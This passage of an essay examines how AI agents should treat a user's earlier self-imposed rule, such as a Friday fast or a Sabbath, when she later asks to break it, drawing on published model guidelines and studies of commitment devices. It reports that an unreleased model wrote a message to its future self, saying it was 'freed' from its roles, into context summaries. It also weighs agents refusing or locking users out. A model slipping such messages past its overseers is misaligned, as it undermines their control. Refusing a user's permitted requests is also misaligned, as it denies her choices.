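Thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they teach little about difficult cases. The cupcake example is one of these. The fondant example is less obvious, but the user's confirmation removes most of the difficulty. In a harder example, the user would have written on Thursday, "You'll ask if I'm sure and I'll say yes. Don't believe me."

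Thezvi notes that the revision also tells the model to check with a user who might regret a request on reflection. According to Clubic, the model may help a user think before sending an angry email, but it must never treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Dworkin reached a similar conclusion about the competent Jehovah's Witness whom everyone expected to regret his transfusion.

A model may draw on what it remembers about a user to help them reflect. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers who has previously said that predictable hours matter. The model can use that priority if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. An agent could bring up a user's reasons for fasting just as openly, and the user could reply that they no longer apply.

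An agent should be more careful about what it tells other people. In another of the new examples, ChatGPT writes to colleagues about changing a restaurant and mentions dietary restrictions, but not the pregnancy the user has confided to it. Likewise, an agent that moves a user's Friday lunch meeting doesn't need to tell her colleagues that she is fasting, let alone that she has stopped believing.

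OpenAI also limits what an agent may do to get what its user wants. In one example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but it may not invent a death in the family. Similarly, if a human partner controls a user's filter, an agent asking the partner to lift it may not falsely claim that the user is ill.

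### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, generally recommends good judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It makes an exception where, without firm commitments, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model. The passage is about which rules Anthropic should give Claude, not which rules a user can make irrevocable for herself. A user could argue that the same reasoning applies to her fast, because if she knows that a good argument will get her lunch, she will think of one. But she has no need to manipulate an agent that will order lunch when she simply asks.

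Claude should consider a person's immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, along with their autonomy and wellbeing. If a fasting user asks for a sandwich at 3 p.m., her immediate desire is to eat, but her deeper goal may be to keep the fast. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. Looking for a hidden will in every request, as some readers of Maimonides do, would go against this guidance.

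Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life. If she wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it her way. What she eats during a religious fast is surely a matter within her own life, even if she believes she owes the fast to God.

The passage on wellbeing gives more support to the earlier instruction. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and should avoid encouraging reliance on itself that the user would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Thursday's instruction somewhat resembles that statement, because in it the user told the agent about a longer-term aim that ordering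 lunch would set back.

Even so, the passage is about depending too much on Claude, and one lunch order hardly makes her dependent. It is also unclear what she would endorse on reflection, because Claude can rarely tell from one message whether she still believes. When a case is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

The constitution also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. If Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting that person's needs. An agent that referred users to a rabbi whenever they asked for lunch would have a similar fault. On an ordinary Friday, then, Claude and ChatGPT should probably both order the lunch, perhaps after asking a question.

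### Where Thursday's instruction is on Friday

For each reply, the software around a language model assembles a text, called the context, from instructions, earlier messages, stored notes and tool results. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The model has no other memory of Thursday's conversation, so if the software leaves out Thursday's rule, the model can't weigh it against a later request.

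| Where the rule is | What the model sees at 3 p.m. | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | Thursday's message, if it still fits | The software drops it or shortens it |
| Saved memory | A short note, if the software retrieves it | The note omits a condition, or survives after she cancels the rule |
| A file of instructions | The file's text, if the agent loads it | A new session doesn't load the file, or someone else edits it |
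| The developer's instructions | The rule, ranked above her request | She can't change it without the developer |
| An external scheduler | Possibly nothing, because another program enforces the rule | The program uses the wrong time zone, or the agent can switch it off |

Where a rule is stored also affects its authority. In the 2025 Model Spec, tool output has no authority by default, which protects users from hostile instructions on web pages. If an agent uses a tool to open a user's notes file and reads "no food on Friday", the user wrote the rule, but it reaches the agent as tool output. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a clarification from October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intended. The user's own file should qualify, but her typed request for lunch has authority without the model having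 to infer her intent.

An agent can also lose track of a rule in a long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant information, possibly without the user knowing. Suppose the window holds 100 pages, and the user and her agent have gone through 130 pages of contracts since she set the rule. If the software kept only the newest 100 pages, it would drop the rule and the first 30 pages of contracts. If it also selected for relevance, it might keep the rule when she wrote "Order lunch" but drop it when she wrote "Get me the usual".

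Such a loss always favours the later request. The agent places the order without asking about the rule, and the user may assume it considered her rule and decided to relent. Saved memory can cause the opposite error. If she ends the rule in one conversation but the stored note remains, the agent may apply the fast again the following Friday. That could be a nuisance to a believer who had moved her fast to Mondays, but it would be worse for someone who had found it hard to leave the religion.

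Some systems summarise old messages instead of cutting them. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* describes a compaction summary as a condensed record of earlier work that lets a system continue in a fresh context window. According to OpenAI's release notes, developers who use its Agents API, which entered public beta in September 2026, can leave compaction to OpenAI. Shortening a rule can easily change it. "No food orders on Friday unless I feel ill" might become "User is fasting Friday, no food orders", which is stricter than what the user said. The model can't detect the change if the original message is gone.

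A model can also add instructions that nobody gave when it writes a summary. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated text, including a message to its future self saying it was "freed" from the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI described the behavior as extremely rare. For a user keeping a fast, a summary that drops a condition is a far more common risk, but both risks are reasons to keep the user's exact words where the model won't rewrite them.

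The model may also change between the user's rule and her later request to break it. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. If a user had set up a weekly fast with GPT-5.1 in February, a different model would have been interpreting her rule by the end of March. OpenAI also tells each model to follow the edition of the Model Spec it was trained on, so a replacement may apply different guidance to the same rule and request.

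Payment systems can add a check that doesn't depend on the model's memory. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to some American subscribers in November 2026, the user reviews the merchant, items and total before an agent pays, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's release notes describe this as a way to authorise spending. It would also give her a chance to stop the usual Friday groceries if the agent tried to buy them despite the fast, and make it harder for her son to order on her account. But the screen would show her the sandwich and its price without the instruction she gave on Thursday.

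### Published rules and actual behavior

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between Claude and its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. A user could not infer from a high overall score how her agent will treat a fast, because the document also covers many other subjects, including sensitive topics and factual accuracy. Separate tests would be needed to measure how well a model keeps a user's rule over a hundred messages, or while she argues with it.

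An agent also needs to be accurate about religious law, because if it misjudges an exemption it will enforce the wrong rule, however faithfully it follows instructions. It might assume that a Jewish traveller may eat on Yom Kippur because a Muslim traveller may eat during Ramadan. It also has to know which school of law a Muslim user follows before it can tell her whether she must make up a voluntary fast she has broken.

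A model that knows religious law may also fail to notice when it applies. It may correctly answer a quiz question about travellers being exempt from fasting in Ramadan, yet refuse a traveller's lunch order because the only rule in its context is "no food in daylight".

A user can partly test how an agent handles such conflicts before she relies on it. On an ordinary day, she could forbid food orders for an hour, ask for lunch, and then ask again in a new session. She could also ask it to order food for a child, or tell it that she feels faint, after warning anyone who might see the message that it is a test. One trial proves little because a model can answer the same message differently, and she would need to test again after the model changed.

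## Ways an agent can answer a request to relent

When the user writes "Please order lunch" at 3 p.m. on Friday, her agent could place the order at once. It could also remind her of the fast, ask a question, make her wait, send her to someone else or decline to help. The most forceful response would be to cancel a meal she had bought for herself. A more forceful response does more harm if the agent has misunderstood her, so it requires more consent from her in advance.

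### Complying at once or after a reminder

Complying at once respects her authority over her own meals, and it suits someone who is ill or ordering for a child. It also requires no prior agreement from her. But it doesn't help a believer who is having a lapse. Thursday's instruction would then only stop the agent from acting on its own initiative, such as by sending the usual Friday groceries.

One experiment suggests that plans often fail without help. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose fruit, a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts to receive a week later. When the researchers came back, they asked what each person wanted right then. About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to have fruit took an unhealthy snack instead. Only about 5 of the 101 who had planned an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

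Read and van Leeuwen suggest that planning is still worthwhile, because the groups that planned to take more fruit also took more. The effect was small for hungry people. Two groups were hungry at the second visit. Based on the published percentages, about six people in 50 took fruit in the group that had planned after lunch, compared with about four in 50 in the group that had planned while hungry.

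However, many participants felt they should take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers discouraged this feeling by telling them they could have anything and claiming not to know what they had picked. An agent that mentioned the fast would encourage the feeling instead, so its users might keep to their plans more often.

The agent can remind the user without requiring an answer. It could write, "I'll order in two minutes. Today is your fast, so tell me if you'd forgotten." This protects someone who has forgotten the fast, and Thursday's instruction is enough to justify it. Repeated reminders work less well, because people stop reading messages they see every week. A woman who has left her religion would also get a religious message each time she ordered lunch on a Friday, perhaps on an account that her husband reads.

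The reminder should probably include an easy way to back out of the request. My Teens World, a website for parents, summarises a six-week study of 280 people who used "one sec", an app that makes people take a breath before opening Instagram or TikTok and then offers to close it. They accepted the offer about 36% of the time, and the offer mattered more than the wait. This is a second-hand account of a secular app, but an agent could easily copy the idea, for example by offering to have dinner delivered at nightfall instead.

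### Asking one question

The most useful question is probably "Just for today, or should I end the rule?" From her answer, the agent will know what to do next Friday, and she won't have to say what she believes. She should also be able to reply "leave it off for now". Asking keeps one bad afternoon from ending her later fasts, and keeps the agent from enforcing a rule she no longer wants. She only needs to have agreed beforehand that a plain "yes" will settle the matter.

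A question from the agent fails if a hungry believer answers without thinking, and it won't stop her if she has thought about it and still wants to eat. People who say "just for today" may also be wrong about what they will do next time. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) analysed the logs of more than 8,000 people who used HabitLab, software that helps people spend less time online. They typically began with demanding restrictions and slipped into easier ones, but many expected to go back to stricter ones soon.

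A user who makes an exception every Friday for two months may still sincerely intend to fast next week. The agent therefore shouldn't conclude that she has lost her faith, but it would be unwise to rely on her expectation that she will fast. It could ask her on a day when she isn't due to fast, such as Tuesday, whether the rule still suits her. The pace of decline in HabitLab is a poor guide to fasting, because someone may visit a website several times a day but fast only once a week.

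An agent that asked about lunch, then coffee, then a biscuit would soon annoy its user. One question per fast day is enough.

### Imposing a delay she chose in advance

On Thursday the user could tell the agent to wait ten minutes after any request for food and then order it if she still wants it. This gives an impulse time to pass and still leaves the decision to her. She must choose the length of the wait and any exceptions in advance. The agent must not extend the wait, because if the fast ends at seven, a second or third delay at half past six would amount to a refusal.

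The best-known experiment on limits of this kind, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their phone apps. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Some participants could lift the block immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend their time that day. Over 12 weeks, the people with limits spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the others on social media, web browsers and YouTube. No one paid them to set limits, yet 78% still had limits that restricted them in the final weeks.

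These figures combine all the versions of the limit, so they don't show how well a wait works compared with an instant override or a block that nobody can lift. The researchers left that comparison for a separate paper. Five years later, in the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still list that paper as forthcoming and call the right amount of friction an open question.

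A short wait might work because a person feels less temptation to open an app when she has to wait several minutes for it than when she can open it now, so her choice may be closer to the one she would have made in advance. In the earlier example of present bias, lunch counted for 7 when it was immediate and 4.2 when it was delayed, while the fast counted for 6. If ten minutes is long enough to make lunch feel delayed, the believer will choose the fast.

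A delay may help less with Friday's lunch than with Saturday's email, which she could otherwise read within a second. The food already takes 40 minutes to arrive, and she asked for it anyway. Hunger is also less likely to disappear while she waits than an urge to check Instagram is.

### Referring her to a key holder

An agent can offer to call the user's rabbi, husband or friend, or it can refuse to act until that person agrees. The user can ignore an offer, so it needs no special arrangement. Requiring that person's consent does restrict her, but it also protects her from having software judge her reasons. A friend who hears her voice may realise that she is ill or has been unhappy with the fast for months.

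The arrangement fails if the key holder doesn't answer. An observant rabbi won't pick up the phone on Saturday afternoon, when the user asks for her email. The arrangement also makes her explain herself to someone whose opinion may matter a great deal to her. On Thursday she should name a key holder who has agreed to the role, a substitute, and a waiting period after which the agent will act without either. Half an hour seems long enough on a fast day. She should also be able to replace the key holder on an ordinary day without his approval.

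### Declining to help or blocking her

The agent can decline plainly: "You asked me not to order food today even if you changed your mind. You can still order it yourself." This is the most helpful answer for a user who meant "hold me to this whatever I say", and she still decides whether to go without food. Declining is justified only if she said beforehand that the rule applies even if she asks again, and said when it ends. Thursday's instruction doesn't justify it, because it only told the agent to place no food orders.

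Declining is much more severe when the user has no other way to get food. If she can't walk to a shop, or is blind and orders everything through her agent, a refusal may prevent her from getting the food at all. Declining also fails a woman who has left her religion, since she would have to work around her own agent.

Some users might prefer a penalty to a refusal. For example, the agent could give $20 of the user's money to charity whenever she has it order lunch on a fast day. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a similar penalty on savings accounts in an experiment with 913 households in the Philippines. Clients chose their own payment schedule and their own penalty for missing payments. Savings rose strongly on average, but 55% of clients broke the agreement and lost money, typically one to two days' wages. The user might likewise break her fast and lose the $20 as well.

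John suggests that clients may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. That could be an argument for stricter arrangements, though anyone who still failed would lose more. Other people make the opposite mistake. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) gave people a tedious online task with tempting YouTube videos beside it and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. A significant share overestimated how much they needed this. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study of 1,248 gym members by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, found that many took up contracts to exercise more, but that mistaken beliefs and noisy judgements explained part of the demand.

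A user's request for a strict rule is only weak evidence that she needs one. The agent could suggest a reminder for the first few fasts and let her choose something stronger if the reminder doesn't help.

Active blocking protects only a user who wants to have no choice later, and it makes every error more serious. The agent may cancel a lunch meant for a neighbour's child, or stop a woman with low blood sugar from ordering juice. The user would need to have agreed in advance to each account the agent may lock, a fixed time when the block ends, and an emergency exit that the agent can't refuse. Even then, an agent should not block food orders, because it can't reliably tell from a user's messages when she needs to eat. A work inbox is a better candidate, since losing access to it for an afternoon seldom endangers anyone.

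### What the secular experiments can show about a fast

These experiments show that people often reverse their plans in a predictable direction, that many want limits on themselves, and that they choose those limits imperfectly. These findings plausibly apply to people who fast, but the rates probably don't, because the Amsterdam participants had made no promise to God about what they would eat and their families weren't keeping to the same plan. By contrast, most of the diabetic patients described earlier avoided breaking a fast close to sunset even when their blood sugar was dangerously low.

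A phone limit can also partly succeed. Someone who spends 22 minutes less on social media has gained something even if she broke her limit twice, but in most traditions a woman who fasts until three and then eats a sandwich has broken the fast. Results measured in average minutes are therefore weak evidence about an all-or-nothing rule.

Success is also harder to define. Read and van Leeuwen could rely on independent raters to rank an apple as healthier than a Mars bar, but an experiment that counted completed fasts would record a success even if the agent had kept food from a former believer until nightfall. A fairer experiment would randomly assign users to a reminder, a delay or a refusal, then ask them a week later and again after several months whether they were glad of what the agent did. Their answers would still need careful interpretation, since a believer and a former believer might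 judge the same response differently.

### What to ask when she sets the rule

Most of the difficulty at 3 p.m. comes from things the agent could have asked on Thursday:

- What is the rule for? The agent needs the purpose to see that a child's lunch falls outside it, and to remind her in her own words.
- When does it start and end, and does it follow her if she changes time zone?
- What doesn't it cover? Illness and danger should always be exceptions, and she may want to add travel or meals for other people.
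- What should the agent do if she asks it to break the rule?
- Which words end the rule completely?
- Has she made a vow, and can anyone else release her from it or keep the rule in force?
- What should happen if she stops believing in it? She may want the agent to stop at once, never raise the subject again, and delete its record of the rule.

The time of day when the user sets the rule matters too. Among the people in Amsterdam who would be hungry when their snack arrived, 23 of the 50 who chose just after lunch picked fruit, compared with 11 of the 50 who chose while hungry. People who have just eaten apparently underestimate how hunger will affect what they want. The user might set a more realistic rule late on Thursday afternoon than after dinner. She might still break it, since about nine of the 11 who chose fruit while hungry later switched to an unhealthy snack.

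The way an agent asks about a rule also influences the user's answers. Allcott and colleagues' surveys guided people through setting limits, and 89% of participants set them. The researchers think that only offering the feature would have had less effect. An agent that guides a user through setting a rule in the same way could lead her to choose a stricter one than she wanted, especially if it lists refusal first. It should start with the gentlest option, then show her the complete instruction before saving it.

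A finished instruction might read:

> I'm fasting on Friday from dawn until nightfall, and I keep Shabbat from Friday sunset until Saturday night. I do both for God, but I haven't made a vow. Use the local time wherever I am. During the fast, don't order food for me, though you can order meals for other people. On Shabbat, don't open my work tools. If I say that I feel ill or that someone is in danger, help at once. If I ask you to break a rule for any other reason, remind me why I made it and wait ten minutes. If I still want it, do it. If I say "End the rule", stop applying it immediately and don't ask why. Only I can end a rule. Never lock my accounts or cancel anything I buy myself. Check with me after four weeks before continuing.

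A user who had made a vow would replace the second sentence with the name of the person who can release her from it, and ask the agent to offer his phone number.

A hungry believer can get around the instruction by typing "End the rule", which skips the ten-minute wait. She would then have to set the rule again before next Friday, which may deter her a little. She could close this loophole by applying the wait to those words too, but then she would also have to wait ten minutes if she ever left her religion. Either version is reasonable, but she should choose between them herself.

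### Friday's and Saturday's requests under the sample instruction

The agent can't see which of the four readings lies behind a message, so it has to rely on what she tells it.

| Reading | Friday at 3 p.m. | Saturday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | "Please order lunch." The agent reminds her, waits ten minutes and orders if she still wants it. | "Show me my email." The agent reminds her and makes the inbox available after ten minutes. |
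| Exemption | "I feel faint. Please order lunch." The agent orders at once and tells her to eat whatever is nearest. | "A patient is in danger and the dose is in my inbox." The agent finds that message at once. |
| Circumstances not foreseen | "Order lunch for the boy next door." The agent orders it without mentioning the fast. | "His mother sent his allergy list to my work address." The agent finds the list and opens nothing else. |
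| Change of belief | "End the rule and order lunch." The agent orders at once and schedules no more fasts. | "End the rule and show me my email." The agent opens the inbox and schedules no more Sabbaths. |

If she writes only "Please order lunch", the agent follows the first row whatever her reason. If the meal is for a child, she sends one extra message, because the reminder prompts her to explain. A former believer who doesn't want to discuss it waits ten minutes and reads one sentence about God, which may annoy her but doesn't hold her to the rule.

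Delay is dangerous when a user is exempt from the fast for health reasons but doesn't say so. A user with low blood sugar may be too confused to mention it, and ten minutes is a long time for her to wait. So the reminder should address her health first: "If you feel unwell, eat something now and tell me. Otherwise, you asked me to remind you that you're fasting for God today. I'll check with you in ten minutes." If the agent knows she has diabetes, it should skip the ten-minute wait.

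The agent should handle the lapse slightly differently on each day. On Friday it needs a second message before it spends her money. On Saturday it shouldn't ask for another message, because sending one might itself break her rule. It can tell her that the inbox will open at 3.10, and if she has put the phone away by then, she won't see it. The agent must not read the messages aloud when the ten minutes are up.

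If a user breaks her Friday fast by having the agent order lunch, her other rules still apply. She asked for one lunch and didn't mention Shabbat, so the Saturday rule still begins at sunset and next Friday's fast stays in place. The agent shouldn't mention the lapse while she is eating, but it can ask a few days later whether she wants to make up the day.

"End the rule" is less clear on Friday, because the user's instruction contains two rules, the fast and Saturday's Sabbath. The agent should end the fast and, once she has eaten, ask whether she still wants to keep the Sabbath. Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which hunger affected people's choices about money and song downloads as well as chocolate bars. A hungry user may therefore drop the Sabbath along with the fast and change her mind an hour later. If she doesn't answer, it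 is safer to begin the Sabbath as planned, because she can still end it by repeating "End the rule."

### Whether a short hard lock may stand

Under the sample instruction, the agent always relents in the end, but some users would want a stricter one. Such a user might have written on Thursday, "I'll tell you I'm sure. Don't believe me."

On one view, the agent must stop enforcing the rule once a competent user has clearly asked twice. The rule rested on her authority, and no one else loses anything if she withdraws it. Wrongly refusing is also worse than wrongly giving in. A believer whose agent gives in has broken her fast by her own decision and can often make up the day, whereas a refusal makes a former believer follow a religion she has left. The agent often can't tell whether the user still believes, and requiring a second request doesn't help much, because a hungry believer will readily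 ask again ten minutes later.

The best objection to this rule is that it takes away something the user sensibly wanted. She knew on Thursday that she would ask twice. If the agent won't help, she can lock her phone in a timed box, and most people would consider that her own business. Protecting her from a restriction she understands and chose seems paternalistic. But the box locks up one object and opens by itself, while an agent may control her food, money and messages at once. That difference supports narrow limits on what an agent may lock more than it supports a ban on locks.

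On the other view, a hard lock is acceptable if it is short and she chose it freely. If she locks her work inbox from noon until six on Saturday, she is in a similar position to a passenger on a six-hour flight who can't get off after a change of mind, and nobody thinks the airline has wronged that passenger. The comparison is imperfect because landing early would inconvenience everyone else on board, while opening the inbox affects only her. Still, people accept short periods in which they can't act on a change of mind.

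Even under the strictest limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants who could not extend their time on an app could opt out of the limits permanently. Only about 4% of the people with limits did so, which suggests that a commitment can be useful even if people can leave it.

A critic of hard locks can reply that six hours every week for ten years is not a short restriction. A woman who stopped believing in the second year would keep losing her Saturday afternoons. The defender's best response is to make the lock expire each time. If she has to set it again every Thursday, she can end it by doing nothing once she stops believing. The lock can then hold against her will only if her beliefs change between Thursday and Saturday, and she would lose access to her work email for at most six hours. Some people will think even that is too much, but it is much less than she could lose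 under a permanent lock.

The same response doesn't work for food, because the agent has to lift a lock on meals when the user says she is ill. It must take her word for that, so she could have the lock lifted whenever she liked.
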